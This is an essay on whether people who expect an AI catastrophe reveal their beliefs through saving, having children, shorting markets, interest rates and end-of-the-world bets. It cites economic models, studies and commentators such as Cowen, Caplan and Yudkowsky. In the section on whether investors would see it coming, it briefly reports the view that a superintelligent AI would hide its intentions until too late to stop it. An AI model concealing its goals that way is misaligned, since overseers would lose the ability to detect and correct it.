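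*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a model in which expecting transformative AI gives households a reason to save more before it arrives, not less. In the model, automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of the automated labour depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives.

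Expected job loss has a larger effect on saving than a moderate risk of extinction. If the 35-year-old in the example expected their job to disappear after ten years with nothing to replace the salary, they would need to save about 69% of their pay with no risk of extinction, and 66% with a 10% risk per decade. A researcher worried about AI risk may have a large pension because they also worry about unemployment.

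Under the same assumptions, people who think they may die early can still justify normal saving if they expect to be poorer should they survive. With γ at 2, a person who sees a 10% chance of dying within ten years, and expects to be 5% poorer in year ten if they survive, has as much reason to save for that year as a person who expects neither. At a 50% chance of death, the expected fall in living standards would have to be about 29%, and at 95% about 78%. Someone at 95% can therefore defend a normal pension only if they expect to be close to destitution in the few futures where they live. A person could hold that view, but a critic could fairly ask whether they had expressed it before.

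An op-ed on ArcaMax, responding to Musk's claim that nobody needs to save for retirement, adds the possibility that AI falls short of expectations. In that case the data centres do not pay for themselves, the stock market falls for years and the government has to reckon with its debts, so people need their savings. The op-ed concedes that saving would be pointless if AI killed everyone, but says this should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy. That is sound advice for someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10%, but it would be strange advice for someone who puts it at 95%, because it ignores the outcome they think most likely.

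In *AI*, an essay of practical advice for worried people, Mowshowitz (2023) recommends keeping up a normal life. He argues that retirement savings, careers and children are worth having in many possible futures, whereas drastic, irreversible changes help only if one forecast comes true. A normal life also preserves friendships and professional connections, and is better for people's mental health. The argument is strongest for people who think doom is moderately likely, since they have the most to lose by being wrong about it. Critics may find the advice convenient because it lets believers do what they would have done anyway.

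### Did fear of nuclear war stop people saving?

The Ramsey rule describes what a person should do, but it might poorly predict what frightened people do. The closest historical test is the Cold War. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989 the share had dropped to 29%.

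In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod had already proposed that a greater threat shortens the time people expect to have and so makes them less willing to put off spending. To test this, he took a standard statistical model of saving in the postwar United States and added measures of how threatened the public felt, including opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thinks the world is to catastrophe. In 1990 he compared 19 developed countries and found that those where more people feared a war tended to save less, a correlation that Chow and colleagues call suggestive.

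Neither design can show much about cause. Taxes, inflation, pensions and the age of the population also changed in the decades after the war, and any of them could have affected saving. Nineteen countries are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their fear of war. Americans, for example, were unusually pessimistic about war and saved unusually little, but they also had easier access to credit than most Europeans. The changes over time don't fully fit the hypothesis either, because American households saved a smaller share of their income at the end of the 1980s than at the beginning, although their fear of war had fallen. According to the abstract of the grant that funded the next study, on Grantome, the earlier work supported the hypothesis "but not conclusively".

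Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett therefore designed a telephone survey of Americans, which they conducted in April and October 1990, and analysed 431 responses. People who expressed more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. Their saving had also fallen, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These relationships held when the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

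This is better evidence because it compares individuals who were each asked about both fear and money. It is still a correlation, and a gloomy person may fear war and neglect savings without one causing the other. Controls for personality only partly deal with that. The sample was small, and the respondents were describing their own finances. The Cold War was also ending by 1990, so people who still feared a nuclear war may have been unusual in other ways. In 1994 Russett and different co-authors examined the American figures over time again, but that approach has the same weaknesses as Slemrod's first study.

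There is stronger evidence on how people respond to threats to their own lives. Chow and colleagues review several studies of this kind:

- When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi at different times, people in the places that had it saved more and spent more on education.
- In an experiment, also in Malawi, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock.
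- People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Together, these results give the critics some support. On average, people who expect to die early invest less in the future, so it is reasonable to look for the same pattern among people who expect AI to kill them. Market economists apply this logic to the whole population, arguing that interest rates would rise if enough people expected extinction.

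But an average response is a poor test of what one person believes. Even among people carrying the Huntington's gene, who had a medical diagnosis, a fall of 30 points means that on balance about 70 in every 100 made the same decision about college as they would have without knowing. Some of these would never have finished anyway, but others graduated, and a critic would be wrong to conclude from this that they didn't believe the test.

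A similar pattern appeared on a national scale in 1983, when around half the country gave Gallup even odds of a world war. If they had all treated this as an even chance of dying, they would have saved almost nothing, but saving did not fall that far. Many may have expected to survive, since a nuclear war need not kill everyone. Others may have held the belief loosely, as people often do with their answers to pollsters. In either case, ordinary people as well as AI researchers can say that a catastrophe is likely and keep saving, and nobody concluded from this that nuclear missiles were harmless.

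### What a parent gains and loses

Having a child is weaker evidence of disbelief than saving for a pension, though critics often treat it as the clearest sign because it seems like the boldest bet a person can make on the future. A pension pays out only in old age, whereas a child changes a parent's life from the first day. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years still has about a 93% chance of enjoying their baby's first year. The risk mostly reduces their chance of later experiences, such as seeing the child grow up and having grandchildren.

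Expecting an AI catastrophe soon can even be a reason to have children. One forum member writes that the prospect of doom might lead them to have children without first saving for childcare, housing and education. Critics would then be citing a choice that resulted from the belief as evidence that the person doesn't hold it.

Others see it very differently. One writer, who thinks AI will more likely than not kill every human within 20 years, had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one and now thinks this will probably never happen. Another would love to have healthy children but does not want them to die early, and says the decision has nothing to do with a career or with having more time to work on AI safety. A third expects to feel helpless to protect a baby from a superintelligence, and looks forward to becoming a parent after it arrives if things go well.

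Waiting to have children makes sense for a 25-year-old who thinks the danger will be over in ten years. It is much less attractive to a 38-year-old, who may then never have them. Two people who think an AI catastrophe is equally likely, and who want a family equally, can therefore make opposite decisions because of their ages.

### Whether it is fair to the child

Whether it is right to create someone who may die young depends partly on the child's life expectancy, not just on the parents' wishes. Suppose a child would otherwise live to 80. A lifelong 10% risk of death per decade would reduce life expectancy to about 54 years, which is longer than Americans born in 1900 could expect. If the risk ended after ten years, life expectancy would be over 72. A lifelong risk of 50% per decade would reduce it to 14 years, and one of 95% to little more than three.

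For most of history, about half of all children died before they were 15. At 10% per decade, the chance that AI kills a child before the age of 18 is about 17%, so a baby born to a parent with Hubinger's credence has much better prospects than almost any baby born before the twentieth century. If those earlier children's lives were worth starting, a modern child's life should be too. Some people who are worried about AI apply this argument to much higher risks. One says that having a child who is expected to die at 10 or 20 can still be a valid choice, and another says they would have wanted to be born even if their parents had known they would die at 10.

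In the same discussion, an opponent of having children points out a weakness in the comparison with the past. Parents in earlier centuries knew that a child might die of an illness, but most expected at least some of their children to grow up and have families. They also had few reliable ways to avoid having children, so having them is poor evidence that they thought the risk acceptable. A parent who puts the risk from AI at 10% can still cite their example, since that parent also expects the child to grow up, but a parent who puts it at 95% would struggle to.

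People also disagree about whether a child who dies along with everyone else has been treated unfairly. One forum member sees a moral difference between this case and that of parents who knowingly have a baby with a fatal disease, because that baby misses what other children of the same age go on to have, while in an extinction no child goes on to have it. But the child still loses the same number of years, so someone who objects to early death because of the lost years won't be comforted that others lose them too.

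Nobody is obliged to have a child just because the child's life would be good. The argument shows at most that having a child is permissible, so someone worried about AI risk is free to decide either way.

### Outcomes worse than death, and time

The figures above account only for the risk of death. Some people worried about AI also fear s-risks (suffering risks), futures in which large numbers of people or other beings suffer for a very long time. Some forum members consider these almost as probable as extinction, while others think the worst versions, in which people now alive are kept in extreme misery, are very unlikely. A person who takes s-risks seriously might refuse to have children even with a low p(doom), because a small chance of a terrible life could outweigh a large chance of a good one. More ordinary dangers, such as war or permanent unemployment, might also influence the decision.

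The writer who no longer expects to raise a family also thinks there is some chance that AI will let people live extraordinarily long lives in close to the best possible conditions. If extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are both possible, a child's expected wellbeing depends almost entirely on two small probabilities, both poorly supported. The writer admits to being frightened by a gamble that looks excellent on average, and most parents would probably feel the same way about taking one on a child's behalf.

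The remaining argument against having children is about time. Someone who thinks the next few years will decide whether humanity survives, and whose job might affect the outcome, could reasonably feel that these are the wrong years to spend caring for a baby. This applies to few people, and even a researcher may work better over ten years with a family than without one. Mowshowitz's reasons for living a normal life are relevant here, since isolation and exhaustion are not obviously good for anyone's work. People in the field have debated the question openly. *Raising children on the eve of AI*, an essay by Julia Wise, directs readers to an exchange between Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka about whether people who care about existential risk should have children at all.

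Wise, a mother of three in Boston, is uncertain about the future in a way that fits neither of the critics' categories. She writes that the world may be about to get "a lot darker or a lot brighter". She mostly pictures her children going to college, getting jobs and doing normal things "with better phones", and she finds it hard to imagine futures in which AI kills many people or makes everybody rich. Carlsmith described the same difficulty, and critics could fairly count it as a sign that her belief is incomplete. But she wrote the essay because she was wondering whether to raise her children differently, so the belief has had at least some effect on her.

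She also quotes a 1948 passage in which C. S. Lewis told people who feared the atomic bomb to keep "doing sensible and human things", such as teaching, playing tennis and bathing the children. Wise likes the passage but thinks it "doesn't do justice" to the need to try hard to avert such futures. Her objection is a good one, because Lewis was advising people who could do little about the bomb. His advice would be a poor excuse for someone who could help prevent a catastrophe but chose not to.

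Other parents are asking the same question as Wise. *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025) describes how parents who expect upheaval from AI, whether they fear it or welcome it, are preparing their children for it. The pathogen researcher, by contrast, is raising children for a world that the researcher expects to disappear. A critic would learn more from how parents like these raise their children than from the fact that they have them.

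### What a critic could ask instead

Having children is close to useless as evidence of whether someone sincerely believes there is a moderate chance of AI catastrophe. People who want children and say the chance is 10% have nearly the same reasons to have them whether or not they mean it. Someone who sincerely puts the chance at 95% might have no children because a child would probably die, or might have one soon because there is so little time. Saving for a pension is a better test at that level because almost all of a pension's value lies in a future the person does not expect to see.

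Arguments about having children also tend to be disagreements about probability. When the writer who had given up on having a family explained why, one reader replied that anyone in that position would very probably be able to raise a family in a fairly normal way. They argued about motives and about what parents in the past had done before their estimates came out. The writer put the probability of doom at about two-thirds, while the reader thought the chance of AI killing the family within 20 years was far below 1%. The writer's decision and the reader's encouragement were each sensible given their own estimates.

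Bloom did better to ask about education than to ask whether the professor should have had children. Money saved for college at a child's birth is useful only after about 18 years. With a 99% risk over ten years, the chance of using it is 1% if the danger ends then, and about 1 in 4,000 if the danger continues at the same rate. A father who loves his children can easily explain why he has them despite those odds. A new college fund would be harder to explain, unless he could withdraw the money early or opened the fund because his wife thinks he is wrong about AI.

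## Shorting the stock market

Someone who expects a catastrophe can act on that belief by saving less. Tyler Cowen thinks people who fear AI should short the stock market, betting that share prices will fall, and that their failure to do so shows what they really expect.

### How a person profits from a fall

Investors can profit from a fall in a share's price by shorting it. An investor borrows the share, sells it for $100, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price has dropped to $60, the investor keeps $40, less the lender's fee. If it has risen to $200, the investor loses $100, and the potential loss is unlimited. This makes shorting a dangerous way to act on a forecast that may take ten years to come true, especially if prices rise first.

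A put option limits the loss. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and someone pays 1 for the right to sell it at 70 at any time in the next year. If the index drops to 40, the put pays 30. If the index never falls below 70, the put expires worthless and the buyer has lost 1. Traders call a put "out of the money" when the selling price it guarantees is below the current price. Puts far out of the money are cheap because they seldom pay.

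### Cowen's argument from 2023 to 2026

Cowen made an early version of the argument in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) reprinted. He wrote that the risk of doom "does not show up in market prices". If AI were going to end the world, he argued, there would probably be a period beforehand when believers could profit by shorting the market and by "going long on volatility", which means holding contracts that gain when prices swing widely. They could at least give the winnings away before the end. When he asked pessimists whether they had adjusted their portfolios, almost all said no. He thought this was because they were too sensible to work out every decision in life from probabilities, and he praised the best of them for trying to make AI safer.

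By October 2024 Cowen was less patient. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) discusses effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of whom worry about AI. Cowen admires how quickly they master new subjects, but says he has never met one who understands finance equally well. He lists ten poor answers to his question about shorting, such as "I don't know when the world is going to end" and "what do I need money for?" Nobody has ever told him that they would study finance and look for a workable method, or that they would soon ask an AI system to find one. He names one exception, the writer Aella, who he believes is in effect short.

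Replying to comments on that post, he recommended repeatedly buying puts with a small percentage of one's wealth. He added that this requires only that prices fall at some point once people recognise that doom might be coming, not that markets are efficient.

In an August 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he proposed spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts and keeping everything else in shares. Buyers wouldn't need to borrow, and those who were wrong could think of the cost as a mistaken insurance policy. His main factual premise is that "many (most? almost all?)" of the bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble, well before everyone dies, in which the puts would pay off.

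### When a put would pay

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the order of events, which a p(doom) does not specify.

| What happens | Share prices beforehand | What a put pays | Can the buyer use the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Normal until the end | Nothing | No |
| Boom, then extinction | Rise | Nothing | There is none, though gains on ordinary shares could be spent during the boom |
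| Market crash before the catastrophe | Fall | Perhaps many times its cost | Yes, until the catastrophe |
| Good outcome | Probably rise | Nothing, unless an ordinary crash comes first | There is usually none, but the buyer can afford the loss |

In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen answers the sudden-extinction objection by pointing out that people who buy puts out of their savings and then die suddenly never had to cut their spending. That is true if they would otherwise have left the money in the bank, but not if they would have donated it to AI safety work. The cost falls mainly on people who survive. Someone who spends $5,000 a year for ten years and never collects ends up about $60,000 poorer, if savings would have earned 4% a year. A person who puts the risk at 10% will probably survive to regret that loss. For a person who puts it at 95%,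 the puts are almost free, because they are unlikely to live to miss the money.

Whether someone with a p(doom) of 10% should bet on a crash depends on how often they think a crash would come before an AI catastrophe. Suppose they think this would happen in a fifth of catastrophes. The chance of a crash and then a catastrophe is 10% × 1/5, or 2%, so a contract that paid $100 only in that case would be worth $2 on average. If it cost $3, the price would imply a 3% chance, and the buyer would lose a third of the money on average. This person should refuse the contract even if they sincerely believe their 10% estimate. Someone with the same p(doom) who thought a crash would come before half of all catastrophes would value the contract at $5 and should buy it.

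Real puts pay in any crash, and their price already includes a charge for recessions and burst bubbles. This helps Cowen's case, because if sellers price puts at fair odds but ignore AI, anyone who agrees with them about ordinary crashes and also fears an AI crash should find puts slightly underpriced. But an extra 2% chance of a crash over ten years is only about 0.2% a year. Sellers of crash insurance usually charge more than fair odds, and a modest mark-up would cancel the advantage.

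Buying insurance at worse than fair odds can be sensible, because money is worth more to people who have become poor. But someone who shorts the market as insurance against an AI catastrophe may not live long enough to spend much of the payout. The money would be most valuable to somebody who could use it to prevent the catastrophe, so Cowen's advice suits a donor to AI safety better than an ordinary saver.

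### Cost and timing

Other critics of the trade say they don't know when the trouble will come or which shares to short. Cowen attributes several of these objections to the podcast host Rob Wiblin and thinks they are easy to refute. If worriers can't tell which shares would fall, Cowen says, then the risk is not very systemic. He adds that if they expect calamities in the next ten years and see the evidence piling up, they should buy some puts now, and they don't need ten-year contracts to do so.

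He is right that a buyer can replace one-year puts every year, but at $5,000 a year, ten years of puts cost $50,000, and only those held in the year of the crash pay out. With a 2% chance of an AI crash over the decade, that year's puts would have to pay $2.5 million, or 500 times their cost, to break even on AI crashes alone. If four-fifths of AI catastrophes followed a crash, as Cowen's "most" might suggest, the chance would be 8% and the puts would have to pay 125 times their cost. These figures overstate the difficulty, since the puts might recover part of the money in an ordinary crash, but they show why a worried person could do the sums and decide not to buy.

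### What an unbought put shows

A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 50% but think that only one in fifty such catastrophes would follow a market crash. That researcher would have a 1% chance of collecting on a put. An investor who has no fear of extinction but sees a 20% chance that the AI boom will collapse has a much better reason to buy one. A critic who inferred each person's p(doom) from whether they bought puts would be wrong about both.

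If someone worried about AI doesn't short the market, this is therefore evidence about whether they expect a crash before the catastrophe, and only indirect evidence about whether they expect the catastrophe. Cowen infers that worriers privately expect AI to turn out fairly well. This follows only if they share his premise that most bad scenarios give investors some warning, and many tell him they reject it.

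Owning no puts is even weaker evidence of insincerity because few people of any opinion are in the habit of buying them. A sincere worrier is almost as likely to own none as an insincere one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Owning none would be stronger evidence against a hedge fund manager who claims to be worried and trades options for a living.

### Fear of AI as a reason to own shares

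The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes in the August post, expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a "non-trivial tail risk" that it kills everyone. He says shorting would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen replies that Chivers can buy puts and keep the rest of his money in shares. This answers the first objection, because a small holding of puts gives up little of the gain from a boom, but it answers the second only if share prices fall before people die.

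Yglesias reports that most of the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety is optimistic about the market. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well. Some recommend large holdings of out-of-the-money call options on share indexes, which pay if prices rise above a set level. They believe AI will become extremely powerful and might then kill everyone, and the first part matters more to an investor. In market terms, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their position is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

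Cowen dismisses such holdings as easy bets. A person can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares, so in his view it is short positions that "reveal your true soul". He is right that owning Nvidia is no sign of fear, since an optimist would own it too. His objection is less convincing for call options, which expire worthless if the economy grows at its usual pace. Investing in AI can also go badly wrong. Cowen himself reported in The Free Press that Situational Awareness, an AI-oriented hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026. And if worriers and optimists both expect a boom, their portfolios should look alike, so a critic can't use them to tell the two groups apart.

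A blog post titled *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces part of a mathematical treatment of the question. It considers an investor who divides their wealth between a safe bond, an AI share and a non-AI share. The result is easiest to see with one share instead of two, where the standard formula is

proportion of wealth in shares = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here μ is the expected return on shares, r is the return on the bond, σ measures how widely share returns vary, and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. If shares return 8% on average with a σ of 16%, the bond returns 4% and γ is 2, the investor should hold about 78% of their wealth in shares. The formula does not include the hazard rate, so the answer is the same whether the investor puts the risk of extinction at 95% or at zero. The pessimist should spend more each year, as the Ramsey rule implies,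 but should divide their remaining wealth between shares and the bond in the same proportions.

In the model, returns follow the same pattern every year until the end, so it leaves out the crash that Cowen expects. It shows that fear of extinction alone is no reason to sell shares. A believer needs a separate reason to think prices will fall first.

People who fear losing their income to AI may even have a reason to buy more AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an event in which AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies do well in that event, so households buy their shares as insurance, which raises the price. With a 1% chance of the event each year and no risk of extinction, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If one such event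 in five kills everyone, the figures drop to 20.5 and 12.0, because no shareholders would survive to receive the dividends.

This insurance is incomplete because much of the gain goes to founders' stakes and other private holdings that ordinary investors can't buy. Chen had AI agents write nearly all of the paper, and Chen's own preface warns of several errors, including a faulty proposition about whether households would block AI development. The pricing model is best treated as an illustration of how such a motive could work, not an estimate of its strength. But anyone with that motive would own AI shares because they were afraid, and their portfolio would look to Cowen like an optimist's.

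### Would investors see it coming?

Many people worried about AI tell Cowen that nobody will have time to sell, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. After hearing this at a conference in Berkeley, he questioned whether the belief is reasonable, rather than whether people sincerely hold it, in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* in October 2024. He argues that people who expect stock prices not to fall beforehand are predicting that neither future events nor further thought will persuade even a few investors that the danger is real. Cowen asks why anyone should hold a view now if another twenty years of evidence and argument won't win over anybody else.

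Cowen returned to the point in August 2026, when someone wrote that AIs would control all infrastructure before any human started to worry. He replied that the writer was a human who was already worried. If the signs are clear enough to convince this person, they should eventually convince others, including investors. But if the end will be too sudden and secret for anyone to notice, it is odd that this person can foresee it.

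The argument about shorting the market is a good objection to people who expect evidence of AI risk to mount in public while investors ignore it. Some people who worry about AI risk can answer that they rely on a theoretical argument, and that the decisive evidence will appear inside a lab too late for anyone to trade on it. But then they should admit that they expect little public confirmation of their view, and they should be less confident in it for that reason.

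The objection also assumes that convinced investors would sell enough to cause a crash, but that depends on what they were convinced of. Suppose investors value shares by discounting future dividends at a rate 3.5 percentage points above the rate at which dividends grow. If they all suddenly accepted Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over ten years, and expected the risk to end after that, shares would lose about 8% of their value. If they expected the risk to continue at the same rate, shares would lose about 23%. A put option with a strike price 30% below the current price would pay nothing in either case, and the same investors might also come to expect higher profits from AI. Hubinger can therefore expect to convince everyone without expecting a crash.

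On the same assumptions, shares would lose more than 85% of their value if all investors accepted a 95% risk over ten years. As Cowen says, someone who puts the risk at 95% but expects no crash is predicting that few investors will agree with them in time.

Recent events give some support to his view that fear of AI can affect prices early. In the interview *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, the economist Paul Krugman mentions reports that a Citrini Research memo imagining AI displacing existing businesses contributed to a fall in the market, though he doesn't know whether the reports are true. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports that AI shares fell sharply in November 2026 as investors worried about tighter regulation and harder permitting for data centres. Neither episode was about extinction, but someone worried about AI who expects governments to become alarmed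 and restrict it has a plausible reason to hold puts on AI companies, even if the catastrophe itself would come without warning.

### What prices can reveal about extinction

Cowen also uses prices as evidence about the risk itself. He calls them "a kind of testing referendum" on predictions of doom and says they don't support those predictions. If he is right, prices are evidence for the charge's third conclusion, that the risk is small, and this argument doesn't depend on what the worriers do with their own money.

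Share and option prices are a poor guide to how likely investors think human extinction is. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains why by comparing assets that pay on the same date. Suppose investors think there is a probability q that everyone will be dead by the day a put and a bond are both due to pay. Each is then worth (1 − q) times what it would otherwise be worth. Dividing one price by the other cancels (1 − q), so the ratio is the same whether q is zero or 50%. The price of a put relative to a bond therefore reflects what investors expect to happen if they survive.

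Interest rates are more promising. Chow and colleagues concentrate on the real interest rate. For the economy as a whole, the Ramsey rule gives

r = ρ + h + γg

Here g is the expected growth of the economy, while ρ (impatience), h (the hazard rate) and γ mean the same as in the rule for a single saver. People who expect to die soon or to be rich lend less, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

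Real rates were far below that level when they wrote. The US 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for at least 30 years or the bond market was badly mispriced. If it was mispriced, they estimated that investors could make $1 trillion or more by betting that rates would rise. This bet suits someone worried about AI better than puts do, because it gains if other investors come to expect either doom or abundance. Real rates have risen since then, which has favored the bet so far.

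The interest-rate argument is much stronger against high estimates of extinction risk than against lower ones. Under the rule, the real rate would be 6.9 percentage points higher if every investor believed in a lasting 50% risk of extinction per decade. A 10% risk per decade would add only about one point, which is hard to detect among other influences on interest rates. Low rates in 2022 were good evidence that investors did not expect extinction or explosive growth soon, but poor evidence that they rejected an estimate like Hubinger's.

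The theory also has gaps. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth in four countries, but found almost no direct evidence on how rates respond to extinction risk. They note that economists expect rates to fall when people fear a disaster that would destroy wealth but leave them alive, because frightened people save more. Someone who fears both extinction and such a disaster can't be sure which effect on rates is larger.

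Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper that disputes the prediction about growth too. In the paper's model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The abstract advises caution in using bond yields to infer what markets expect of AI.

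### How bond yields move when labs release models

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether news about AI affects bonds. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if investors thought each new model brought doom or abundance closer.

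To check whether this was chance, they drew 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years and measured the changes around those. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a fall as large as the real one was unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.039, after allowing for the number of bonds tested). The result for a window of 30 days was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A second test with different assumptions gave weaker results for both windows.

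They also sorted the releases using forecasts from the website Metaculus. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the first group. This suggests that investors were reacting to the pace of AI progress, but not in the way that Chow and colleagues' theory predicts.

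In a simple model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. The second interpretation is hard to accept. Thirty releases would have lowered the probability by nearly 3 points, so investors must have started with a probability of at least 3% a year, about three times the hazard rate that Hubinger's estimate implies. That alone should have put real rates above 3%, but the US ten-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as that AI gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot, or may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They say they can't tell from their data which is right.

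Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with a broader set of 47 releases. Of these, 24 were closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero.

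Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to see why one kind would make doom seem less likely and the other more likely. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect different people to profit from the two kinds, or that open models lead more companies to borrow. He found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with the other paper's result. Both studies have few events, many of them close together. They provide no good evidence that investors have considered and dismissed the risk of extinction, and no evidence that investors fear it.

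### Real interest rates in 2026

In March 2026, Basil Halperin, one of the economists who proposed the interest-rate test, was still explaining why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Real rates have climbed since then. The US ten-year real rate averaged 2.18% in June and 2.78% in October, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), from the Federal Reserve database FRED. It was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) had shown in September that most of the year's rise in ten-year rates was in real rates, not in expected inflation.

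Interest rates can rise because people want to borrow more or because they want to save less. By August, real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also attributes part of the rise to AI companies' borrowing, according to *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026).

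Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this effect. Economists at AMRO, a research body for Asian governments, looked at 14 occasions since 2023 when Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle announced new bonds. Ten-year real yields rose by about 0.03 percentage points more on those days than on other days. Even if all 14 increases had been permanent, they would add up to only about 0.4 percentage points.

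Brooks thinks government deficits matter more, as he had argued in August in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026). He treats the November fall in AI shares as a natural experiment. If the AI boom had been keeping long-term yields up, they should have dropped when investors began to doubt it, but they hardly moved. One week is weak evidence. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated how AI affects interest rates.

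The ten-year real rate is now about 1.3 points higher than it was at the end of 2022. The rule would predict a rise of about one point if every investor believed Hubinger's 10% and expected the danger to last. It would predict the full 1.3 if investors instead expected growth to be about two-thirds of a point faster each year, with γ at 2. Borrowing by companies and governments could also explain the rise, so the rate alone doesn't show how much of it, if any, comes from fear. But a rate of 2.9% is far too low if most investors see a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, unless something else is pushing it down by several points. People who believe the chance is 50% therefore have to explain why the bond market is wrong, which Hubinger doesn't have to do.

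## Bets about the end of the world

A put option pays only if share prices fall before the catastrophe. Two people can instead bet on the catastrophe itself, but an ordinary bet is useless to the pessimist. Someone who stakes $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030 loses the money if they are wrong and can't collect if they are right, so they should refuse the bet even if their p(doom) is 99%.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) gives a simple remedy: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." The pessimist gets money at the start and can spend it before any catastrophe. If the world still exists on an agreed date, the pessimist pays back a larger sum.

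### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

Caplan (2017) published the terms of the best-known bet of this kind. In January 2017 he paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if a disaster killed 99% of people. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control. The bet therefore covers fewer outcomes than most people include in their p(doom).

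Yudkowsky explained his motives in a comment below the bet's terms. In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit this record by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", though he added that people might read something into his feeling that survival to 2030 was the most he could ask for. Because the bet was partly a joke, it is not a reliable measure of Yudkowsky's credence.

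### A bet that is also a loan

Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, and this is a real rate because the bet adjusts for inflation. If the world survives, Yudkowsky will in effect have borrowed $100 at 5.5%. Caplan says he sees the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. The US ten-year real rate was still below it in December 2026, at 2.9%.

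Whether such a loan is attractive depends on how the borrower values later money. Let d be the yearly return that would persuade them to wait for a payment if they were certain to survive, and let p be their credence that the world will end before the repayment date. Repaying $200 in 13 years is then a burden of (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + d)^13 in today's money. The borrower gains if this is less than $100, which means that p must be greater than

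1 − (1 + d)^13 / 2

When d is 2%, the borrower gains only if p is above 35%, but when d is 6%, the borrower gains even if p is zero. The table also includes two later bets, both with the activist Greg Colbourn, in which the money doubles in about 3.7 years, a real rate of about 21% a year.

| Yearly return the borrower wants for waiting | p(doom) needed for the 13-year bet | p(doom) needed for a 3.7-year bet |
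|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 6% | none | 38% |
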